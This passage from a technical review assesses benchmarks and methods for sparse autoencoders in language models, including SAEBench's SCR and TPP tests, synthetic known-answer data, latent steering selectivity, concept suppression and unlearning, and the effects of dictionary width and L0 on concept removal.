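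To test whether the scores can distinguish closely related autoencoders, which developers compare most often, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. For SCR with ten latents, the choice of version explained only 9 percent of the variation in scores. A different version came first for each seed, which would happen by chance more than a third of the time. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions: four measures of reconstruction, two scores from the larger version of sparse probing, and RAVEL's overall score. The tests ranked the very different autoencoders in the previous check in mostly the same order, so large gaps between types of autoencoder are more believable than small ones.

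### SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with known answers

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces a language model's activations with artificial ones built from known concept directions. The standard version has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. A few concepts are common and most are rare. Two thirds of the concepts belong to trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and never with a sibling, much as "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but exclude each other. The concepts are also linked by weak random correlations.

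Since the experimenters know every direction, they can score a dictionary directly. One score is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its paired concept. Another is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its best-matching concept.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best of the types tested, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on labeled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained the information in an easily readable form. If a latent with precision and recall of 0.88 were used to remove a concept, it would miss 12 percent of the inputs that contain the concept, and 12 percent of its activations would occur where the concept is absent. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

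Good reconstruction did not show that an autoencoder had matched the concepts well. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations best but matched the concepts poorly. When the experimenters represented the same concepts in fewer dimensions, these autoencoders' reconstruction improved while their match to the concepts got worse, evidently because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Stronger correlations between concepts also tended to improve reconstruction and lower F1 slightly, as expected from hedging.

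These data contain no circles or other curved concepts, so the failures can't come from concepts that need several dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training. The width of the dictionaries is part of the explanation, however, because they had 4,096 latents for four times as many concepts, which makes some hedging almost inevitable. The experimenters chose this ratio because they expect a real model to have more features than any dictionary has latents. But nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they correlate, so 0.88 doesn't estimate how well real latents perform.

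### SCR and TPP against the known answers

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data, covering five types and seven levels of L0. If SCR and TPP measure quality, their rankings of the autoencoders should roughly agree with a ranking by how well the latents match the true directions. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

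| Test | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common concepts | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare concepts (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

The dictionaries should have no room for the rare concepts, so a good test should show no correlation for them. But TPP showed a stronger correlation for rare concepts than for common ones. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing between the two groups. Sparse probing did better, with correlations between +0.49 and +0.87 for common concepts when it used 16 latents.

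SCR with ten latents does fairly well in the table, but it failed another check. Chanin built a perfect dictionary, with latents that exactly matched the 4,096 most common concepts, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. This may be because the test switches off a fixed number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, a single latent carries the unwanted concept, but the test still switches off nine others. A dictionary that spreads the concept over ten latents would avoid this penalty. The same mechanism could explain why the correlation turns negative with 100 or 500 latents.

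Chanin then altered the artificial data in three ways. With ten latents, SCR's correlation was +0.90 when concepts varied more in strength, +0.30 when they occurred half as often, and −0.10 when they occurred one and a half times as often. This swing is one of the audit's most striking results but also one of its weakest, because each figure comes from five trained autoencoders and a single seed. Two unrelated rankings of five items typically have a correlation about 0.5 above or below zero. When Chanin included the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones, the correlations varied much less, at +0.64, +0.55 and +0.13.

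The correlation also depended on the batch size of SCR's own probe. On the original artificial data, it was +0.79 with the standard batch size of 16 and +0.54 with a batch size of 64. That calculation included the perfect and damaged dictionaries too.

### Whether to drop both tests

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, since its scores are mostly noise when few latents are used and fall during training when many are used. SCR with about ten latents is somewhat useful as a rough indicator, but it ranks the perfect dictionary poorly, which is a serious flaw. For both tests, results with hundreds of latents deserve little weight.

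Dropping them would leave a gap, as another of Chanin's experiments shows. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that every latent fired on the same inputs as before but added the wrong vector to the activation. This made the dictionary useless for removing anything, but both versions of sparse probing and automated interpretation gave it practically the same scores as the original, because they depend only on when latents fire. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and RAVEL's overall score from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, although its scores for the intact dictionary already varied by 0.029 between runs. The most reliable test in the audit, the larger version of sparse probing, therefore does not measure the part of the autoencoder that determines what an edit does. RAVEL is the only test that held up in the audit and involves an edit. But it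 covers only a few attributes of cities and Nobel laureates, and Chanin could not check it against known answers because it requires a real language model.

Chanin acknowledges several other limits. The checks on training and on known answers use one language model and one kind of artificial data. The four autoencoders with long training runs used one seed each, and the Matryoshka versions may still have been improving after 300 million tokens. Passing every check would not prove that a score is accurate for a language model. The audit also leaves out the *SAEBench* test of unlearning, which uses models trained to follow instructions.

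Chanin, who carried out the audit, is also an author of *SAEBench* and helped to build its absorption test. Some of its other authors had expressed doubts before the benchmark appeared. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that SCR and TPP should serve only as additional evidence within a broader set of tests. They had also noticed that an untrained autoencoder did fairly well on TPP, and suggested that this was because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than those trained on the real one. They argued that this did not discredit the test, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP is meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model. Chanin's results come from comparing autoencoders on the same model, so this argument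 does not answer them.

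## Latents that detect one concept but change several

A sentence has a subject, a tense and a tone all at once, but most labelled datasets record only one or two such properties. SCR, TPP and RAVEL, for example, don't test whether an edit to a text's subject also changes its tense. Mueller and colleagues therefore wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
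- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The researchers could raise the correlation between being positive and being about science from 0 to 1 in the training data by including more sentences that were both. The test sentences had no such correlation, so testing on them would reveal a latent that had merged the two.

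Mueller and colleagues ran their experiments on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders, as well as SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in space. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences and can, in theory, separate correlated concepts. The sparse shift autoencoders used the final layer instead, which complicates the comparison. As references, the researchers used published autoencoders trained on ordinary text and linear probes trained with the labels.

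### Most latents track one concept

The first test measured how strongly each concept value, such as "past" or "science", correlated with its best-matching latent on the test sentences. The probes did much better than any autoencoder until the correlation between "positive" and "science" in the training data reached 0.9, when the probes' performance dropped sharply. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

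To find out where the autoencoders fell short, they trained classifiers on all the latents together and summarised how much each latent contributed to predicting each concept with two scores. The disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of a latent's contributions across concepts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four concepts, a latent that helps to predict only tense scores 1, one that helps equally with tense and voice scores 0.5, and one that helps equally with all four scores 0. The completeness score applies the same calculation to one concept's contributions across latents. It is 1 if a single latent makes the entire contribution and 0 if all latents contribute equally. The two scores are correlational counterparts of isolation and completeness, because they depend on how latents predict concepts in the input, not on the effects of changing the latents.

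All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, unlike the model's own neurons, but relatively low on completeness. Most latents therefore tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, as feature splitting would predict. For most types of autoencoder, probes restricted to a small number of latents stopped improving with more than about ten, but with the ReLU type they were still improving between 10 and 50.

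Latents other than these ten may also carry the concept. In a dictionary of 10,000, a concept spread evenly over ten latents would still have a completeness of 0.75, and one spread evenly over 1,000 would have 0.25. A low score therefore suggests that considerably more than ten latents carry the concept.

### Steering one latent at a time

Given these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a latent might have too little effect on its own concept but would rarely affect others. They took the latent that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, added the reconstruction error back, and ran the remaining layers. A probe on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ after steering the latent for value $i$, the two scores are

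$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|},$$

where the sums cover only values of other concepts. Selectivity is low if the latent for "science" also changes tense. Independence is low if latents for other concepts also change "science". Both can exceed 1, because the intended effect is not part of the sum below the line. The table gives the averages, with the best single result in brackets.

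| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.76 (1.25) |
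| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.72 (1.21) |

A selectivity of 0.30 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. For "science", the sum covers seven values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so each changes on average about half as much as "science" does. At 0.84, the best average in the table, each would change about a sixth as much. The score somewhat overstates the side effects, because a shift from present to past tense is counted twice, once for each value. Even so, most latents clearly affected more than their correlations suggested.

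The ReLU results deserve less weight than the others because the ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse. On a typical input, 40 to 50 percent of their latents were active, compared with under 3 percent for the TopK autoencoders. The correlation between concepts in the training data explains little of the spillover. Raising that correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two.

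Correlations in the autoencoder's training data could still matter in individual cases. Mueller and colleagues steered a "science" latent while Gemma continued a story that began "Once upon a time". With an autoencoder trained on uncorrelated concepts, the story turned to a girl with congenital heart disease. With one trained on data in which every science sentence was positive, the girl was also brave.

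### Effects that add up and still spill over

Spillover might come from latents interfering with one another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two latents separately, adding the effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They call latents "disjoint" if the two results agree:

$$\Delta(\text{both}) = \Delta(\text{first}) + \Delta(\text{second}).$$

Across five strengths, from a tenth of a latent's highest activation to five times it, the sums explained almost all the variation in the joint effects. $R^2$ was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder in the table, even when the concepts were strongly correlated in training. Interference between latents therefore can't explain the spillover.

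A small example shows how effects can be disjoint without being independent. Suppose the decoder direction of a "science" latent is $(1, 0)$ and that of a "past tense" latent is $(0, 1)$. The later layers read "science" along $(1, 0)$ but "past tense" along $(0.5, 1)$. The effects of adding one unit of each latent are:

| Latents steered | Change in "science" | Change in "past tense" |
|---|---|---|
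| "Science" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Past tense" | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, and the decoder directions are perpendicular. Yet the "science" latent still changes the tense, because the layers that read tense are sensitive to its direction. Any linear computation downstream would pass the additivity test, no matter how much it mixed the concepts. Perpendicular decoder directions therefore don't guarantee separate effects unless the later layers read the concepts along those same directions.

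Some of this sensitivity may come from the language model rather than the dictionary. Mueller and colleagues could control the correlations in their own sentences but not those in the text Pythia and Gemma were trained on. If scientific writing in that text used the passive more often than fiction did, a model that predicts scientific writing might reasonably predict more passives too. Even a perfect "science" latent would then have low selectivity for voice. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a badly learned latent.

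### Reading a concept and writing it

The disentanglement score and the choice of a latent by correlation both depend only on when a latent fires, not on what it adds to the activation. For instance, a latent that fires on "yesterday" would detect past tense well, but the next verb might get its tense from other latents.

Mueller and colleagues cite a finding by Arad and colleagues that the latents detecting a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those controlling it in the output. If so, Mueller and colleagues may have steered the wrong latents. They therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to the final probe's output.

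The new latents had much larger effects on their target concepts, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. This makes sense because selecting by attribution favours latents with a large effect on the target, regardless of their effects on everything else. Choosing latents that "write" a concept solves weak steering, but to prevent spillover, a selection rule would also have to penalise effects on other concepts, which requires labels for those concepts.

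### Comparing latents with neurons

Latents can have low selectivity and still be better than neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni et al.) compared the two directly in Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using five datasets with labels for parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and types of encyclopedia entry.

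They first measured overlap. For each concept, they listed the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation, then divided the number that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. If two lists shared 20 entries, for example, the overlap would be 20 out of 140, or 14 percent. For the four parts of speech in Gemma, overlap fell from about 38 percent for neurons to about 18 percent for the latents of a 16,000-latent dictionary. The measure is crude because a latent that is strongly active on all text will appear on every list, and a latent can count as shared even if it fires at 50 for one concept and 500 for another.

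The second measure takes such differences into account. For each latent, Fereidouni and colleagues estimated the distribution of its activations on each of the $k$ concepts. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The separability score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{divergence}}{\log_2 k}},$$

averaged over all latents. It is 0 if a latent's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if they never overlap. In Gemma, the average rose from 0.37 for neurons to 0.71 for the latents of a 65,000-latent dictionary on news topics, and from 0.32 to 0.45 on emotions, the smallest gain. A latent that fires on only one concept automatically scores 1. This may flatter sparse dictionaries, because a rare latent can meet the condition by chance.

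Even a latent whose activations separate concepts well can respond to more than one of them. Fereidouni and colleagues looked at six news items that mixed two topics, including one about an Air Force software contract for Microsoft and Dell. The label was "business", and the activations of three well-separated units (one neuron and two latents) were in their usual range for business but shifted towards the range for science and technology. Switching off such a latent would affect both topics.

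### Suppression weighted by probability

Fereidouni and colleagues call their method of adjusting suppression to a latent's activation level Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from labelled examples how often each latent takes each activation level on each concept.
2. When a latent fires at level $x$ on a new input, calculate the posterior probability of the target concept $c$, which is its probability given that level. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, this is $\pi = f_c(x) / \sum_m f_m(x)$, where $f_m(x)$ is the density of level $x$ under concept $m$.
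3. If $x$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of the latent's average for the target, multiply the activation by $1 - \pi$. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Suppose the target is "business" and a latent's activation has density 0.06 under "business" and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 under the other three topics. Then $\pi$ is 0.6, so the latent keeps 40 percent of its activation. A latent with the same density under all four topics keeps 75 percent, so the method also weakens latents that carry no information about the target.

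It applies to every latent in the layer except those that fire on fewer than 10 percent of a concept's examples, so the editor doesn't have to choose how many latents to include. But it leaves out the narrow latents that absorb part of a general concept, such as the one for "short" in the first-letter study.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Gemma lost on the target concept and, on average, on the other concepts in the same dataset. The dictionary had 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93.

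| Dataset | Neurons: target | Neurons: others | Latents: target | Latents: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| News topics | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Named entities | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |

Fereidouni and colleagues score each edit by subtracting the loss on other concepts from the loss on the target. On this measure and its equivalent for the model's confidence, the method worked better on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons across four Gemma dictionaries. But subtracting the losses favours stronger edits. On parts of speech, editing neurons removed more than five points from the target for every point of collateral damage, while editing latents removed only about two. The ratio was also worse for latents on news topics, though excellent for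 both. On the other three datasets, latents had both the better difference and the better ratio. A fairer test would compare edits that remove the same amount of the target.

The dictionary helped much less when the most active units were zeroed completely, with latents giving better results in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, zeroing lowered scores for the target and the other concepts by the same 67.6 points. On news topics, it was far less selective than its difference in accuracy suggests. That difference was 0.602, against 0.601 for the weighted method, but the model's confidence in the correct answer fell by 43.4 points on the target topic and 42.8 on the others.

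The weighted method also caused the smallest rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in all 25 Gemma settings. On DeepSeek, it again generally removed concepts more selectively from latents than from neurons, but perplexity rose by between 1.3 and 7.1 with the autoencoder, compared with less than 0.3 without it. Poor reconstruction of DeepSeek's activations might be the reason, although the paper does not investigate this.

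### From steering to removal

In both studies, latents responded more selectively than neurons, but there was little evidence that a concept can be removed through one latent. Mueller and colleagues found that each concept was spread over many latents, and Fereidouni and colleagues' weighted method achieves its precision by adjusting a large part of the dictionary.

The two studies seem to disagree about side effects, but they measured different things. Fereidouni and colleagues edited the last layer, and only at the token that produced the label, so no later layer could turn a change in one concept into a change in another. The other concepts they checked were alternatives to the target, measured on different inputs. For example, they tested whether an edit against "business" damages the recognition of sports news, but not whether it changes the tense or tone of business news. Mueller and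 colleagues edited a middle layer and measured concepts that occur together in one sentence, which is a harder test of isolation and closer to ordinary text.

Their test used upward steering, so its results don't transfer directly to removal. Suppose a latent's highest activation is $m$ and it typically fires at half that level. Setting it to $5m$ adds $4.5m$ of its decoder direction, while zeroing it subtracts only $0.5m$, one ninth as much. On inputs where the latent is inactive, steering adds the full $5m$ and zeroing does nothing. If effects grew in proportion to the change, the ratio of unintended to intended effects would be the same for both edits wherever the latent fires. The additivity results make proportional effects plausible, but they concern pairs of latents and don't establish proportionality for zeroing.

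Removing a concept also means zeroing all of its latents, so their side effects can accumulate. Suppose a concept has ten latents, and zeroing each one lowers the concept by 1 and shifts tense by 0.5. If all the shifts are towards the past, zeroing all ten lowers the concept by 10 and shifts tense by 5. If the shifts have random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is only about 1.6. Each latent is equally selective in both cases, so the side effects of removing the whole concept can't be predicted from scores for single latents. Finding those effects would require zeroing all of the concept's latents together in a middle layer and measuring the other concepts in the same sentences, which neither study did.

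## Dictionary size and sparsity

Removing a concept calls for a dictionary that represents each concept with few latents and keeps other concepts out of those latents. The two settings that matter most are the dictionary's width and its L0. The best width is unclear in theory, because hedging is worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption is worse in wide ones. The results of the two main experiments also seem to conflict, since wider dictionaries made concepts harder to remove in one and easier in the other.

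### Wider dictionaries in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained the more than 200 autoencoders in *SAEBench* on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so that they could compare them directly. They trained seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. The main results on width come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and are averaged over the autoencoders with an L0 between 40 and 200.

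For every type of autoencoder, wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. But absorption got worse for every type, and the SCR score fell for most, meaning that removing an unwanted cue worked less well. These results are compatible because a latent for commas is easier to describe than one for all punctuation, but switching it off removes less of the punctuation concept.

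The trends continue at larger sizes. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, reconstruction and interpretability improved as the number of latents increased from 16,000 to a million, but absorption, SCR and TPP worsened.

The fall in SCR could simply result from switching off a fixed number of latents in every dictionary. The main results use 20, which is 0.5 percent of the smallest dictionary but only 0.03 percent of the largest. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared the two larger widths again, switching off between 5 and 500 latents. They report that most autoencoder types still did worse at the larger width, and they suspect feature splitting or absorption is the cause.

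This check makes the trivial explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it compares equal numbers of latents rather than equal shares of the dictionary. In a December 2024 post about an earlier set of autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries were clearly better when the budget and L0 were low. When they allowed up to 500 latents, they saw no clear advantage for wider dictionaries. The budget therefore seems to matter, even if it isn't the only factor.

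SCR improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents for only two types of autoencoder: ReLU, which had the lowest scores of any type, and Matryoshka, which had the highest. Absorption in the Matryoshka autoencoders also hardly worsened with width. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the nested training, which preserves general latents alongside the narrow ones. However, the Matryoshka type had no such advantage in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. In Gemma-2-2B, the advantage often disappeared when L0 was above 200.

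A dictionary's nominal width can also be misleading. In the 2024 results, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than the other types, but they had the most after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method. The researchers think many latents in the earlier versions were dead, meaning they never fired. If so, those dictionaries were effectively narrower than their nominal width.

### Forgetting fictional authors

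Hatua and colleagues found that wider dictionaries helped, at least in their larger models. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. A model can learn about these authors only from TOFU, so it is clear what information should be removed.

The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 (117, 345 and 774 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B on these questions. They then trained ReLU autoencoders of five widths on every layer. To make a model forget an author, they applied their graded suppression to the 50 to 500 latents with the highest contrast.

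If $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the model's losses on the forget and retain sets, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the edited one, the selectivity of an edit is

$$S = \frac{L_F(M') - L_F(M) + \epsilon}{L_R(M') - L_R(M) + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-5}.$$

A value above 1 means the edit does more damage to the forgotten author than to the retained ones. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the ratio stable when the changes are close to zero. The table gives the average over all layers.

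| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

As dictionaries grew, selectivity fell slightly in the smallest model and rose in the others, although the last figure for GPT-2 Medium has a wide margin of error (±0.86). In GPT-2 Large, edits with 4K or 8K latents were hardly selective at all, and most of the gain came in the step to 16K. This looks more like a failure of the two smallest dictionaries than a steady benefit of width, though the paper doesn't investigate the jump.

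Hatua and colleagues suggest that wider dictionaries help when they give the forget and retain sets more separate latents. To test this, they counted a latent as active on a set if its average activation there was positive, then divided the number of latents active on both sets by the number active on at least one. They did this for the 2,048 latents that most favoured the forgotten author, and again for all latents that weren't dead.

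| Model | Top 2,048: 4K | 16K | 64K | All: 4K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.972 | 0.654 | 0.455 | 0.902 | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.899 | 0.694 | 0.468 | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.739 | 0.944 | 0.343 | 0.331 |

The GPT-2 models roughly fit the explanation, but Llama doesn't. When Llama's dictionary size increased from 4K to 16K, overlap among its top latents rose, yet selectivity rose too, from 3.08 to 4.35. Overlap among all latents fell sharply over the same step, but barely changed beyond 16K, while selectivity rose to 6.06.

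Both measures are crude because they ignore how strongly a latent fires on each set. The top 2,048 latents also make up half of the smallest dictionary but only 3 percent of the largest, so the selection is much stricter in the larger dictionaries.

### Problems with the selectivity results

A ratio hides the strength of an edit. Raising the loss by 0.03 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set gives a selectivity of about 3, and so does raising them by 3 and 1, but the first edit has removed almost nothing. Hatua and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the changes separately, calculated from median perplexities:

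| Model | 4K: forget | 4K: retain | 64K: forget | 64K: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94.3 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 20.6 | 12.7 | 108.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.2 | 3.0 | 132.7 | 23.8 |

In Llama, the widest dictionary caused sixteen times as much forgetting as the narrowest, but also eight times as much damage to the retained authors. A stronger edit with the narrow dictionary might have done as well. In GPT-2 Medium, the edits became about five times weaker, and the ratio of forgetting to retain damage barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.4. The selectivity table shows a gain there, but it averages the ratios of individual runs, and a few runs with very little retain damage can raise that average. GPT-2 Large benefited most clearly, with five times the forgetting for less than twice the damage.

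The experiment also doesn't isolate width from sparsity. Hatua and colleagues describe the sparsity settings as the same across widths, but in their appendix the penalty weight is inversely proportional to the number of latents for GPT-2 and constant for Llama. The appendix also applies the penalty to the average activation instead of the sum. If this average runs over the latents, then going from 4K to 64K latents divides the penalty on the same total activation by 16 in Llama and by 256 in GPT-2. The wider dictionaries may therefore have been much less sparse, but the paper doesn't report the L0 values needed to check.

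The autoencoders also saw only the retained authors during training, so they probably reconstruct text about the forgotten ones less well. The edit doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so inserting the autoencoder could raise the loss more on the forget set than on the retain set, even with no latents suppressed. Better reconstruction of the retained authors could then increase selectivity without separating concepts any better. Hatua and colleagues don't report the losses with the autoencoder inserted and all latents unchanged, a control that would show how much this matters.

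### Where extra width stops helping

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many latents it takes to pick out a concept. Their concepts were ten image classes and the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews. For each concept, they ranked the latents by how well each detected it, then counted an input as an example of the concept only if all of the top $N$ latents fired on it. The best $N$ is the smallest one that gives the highest F1 score.

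Among ReLU autoencoders with similar L0, wider dictionaries tended to need fewer latents (rank correlation −0.68 for images and −0.40 for reviews). Among TopK autoencoders, L0 explained much of the variation in the best $N$, while width explained almost none.

These results concern detection, and removal can require a different set of latents. Zhang and colleagues look for latents that fire together on the concept. When a concept is split into separate latents, such as those for commas and periods, these may never fire on the same token, but removing the concept requires editing all of them.

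A dictionary can also be too wide. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that mark out regions in medical images, compares dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The smallest had broad latents that mixed concepts, while the largest split concepts into fragments and had many more dead latents. The middle size gave the best balance between reconstruction and interpretability. That comparison doesn't include concept removal either, and the best size for one model and dataset may not be the best for another.

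### The best L0 depends on the task

In *SAEBench*, no single L0 was best for everything:

| L0 | What it favoured |
|---|---|
| Low | Interpretability of single latents |
| Moderate | SCR and sparse probing |
| High | Reconstruction, less absorption, RAVEL and TPP |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but scores on RAVEL and TPP were best above 400, well outside the usual range. They suggest that very sparse dictionaries have to pack several concepts into each active latent. Someone who cares more about removing a concept cleanly than about readable latents might therefore accept a higher L0.

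Zhang and colleagues found a limit to this when they tested 36 of the *SAEBench* autoencoders on the first letters of tokens. At low L0, the latent for a general concept fired in only 41 percent of the cases where the latent for a more specific concept did, as expected from absorption. This share rose to 91 and then 99 percent as L0 increased, but by then the general latent also responded to unrelated things. In TopK autoencoders, the general latent usually had a positive value even when it did not fire. It was excluded because $k$ other latents had larger values, so it would have fired at a higher $k$.

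### Why too low an L0 mixes concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many concepts are typically present at once. When L0 is below that value, latents that mix concepts give a lower reconstruction error, even if the dictionary has enough latents for all the concepts.

Two concepts are again enough to see why. Let "nurse" and "hospital" have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Suppose 20 percent of inputs contain only "nurse", 20 percent only "hospital", 20 percent both, and the rest neither. A tied autoencoder without constant terms has one latent for each concept, but only one of them may fire on any input. If the "hospital" latent stays pure and the "nurse" latent may tilt towards "hospital", the best direction for the "nurse" latent is about (0.85, 0.53). The squared errors are:

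| "Nurse" latent | Only "nurse" | Only "hospital" | Both | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Mixed, (0.85, 0.53) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.076 |

The mixed latent compensates for the one that isn't allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, with any number of concepts, the loss favors such mixing whenever some inputs contain more concepts than the number of latents allowed to fire. Tilting a latent slightly toward another concept lowers the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt, but raises the error on other inputs only in proportion to the square of the tilt. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the loss, and training moves away from it.

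This harms removal as much as hedging in a narrow dictionary does. If an editor zeroes the mixed "nurse" latent and adds the reconstruction error back, an input with both concepts goes from (1, 1) to (−0.17, 0.28), which destroys most of "hospital". An input with only "nurse" goes from (1, 0) to (0.28, −0.45).

Even the pure dictionary would be unreliable here. When both concepts are present and the "hospital" latent takes the only active slot, "nurse" is entirely in the reconstruction error, so switching off the "nurse" latent has no effect.

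Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested the idea on artificial data with five concepts, two of which were present on average. They started an autoencoder from the correct solution, but training with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 corrupted that solution. When one concept was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four gained some of its direction, and when the correlation was negative, they gained a negative amount. There was no mixing when the concepts were uncorrelated.

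The proof doesn't fully explain this pattern. It covers autoencoders without constant terms, where co-occurrence alone causes mixing and the mixing is always positive. The trained autoencoders had constant terms, which can absorb the average contribution of an uncorrelated concept, as in the earlier hedging calculation. That would leave only the correlated part to mix.

A larger test used 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered every concept. At an L0 of 5, all of its latents mixed concepts together, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers commonly choose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct one.

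At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. An autoencoder that started too high, at an L0 of 20, and came down to 11 during training learned the right concepts, while one that started too low, at 2, and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents at once, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of the correct L0. They calculated the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, because these directions will resemble each other if many latents have absorbed part of the same concept. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0.

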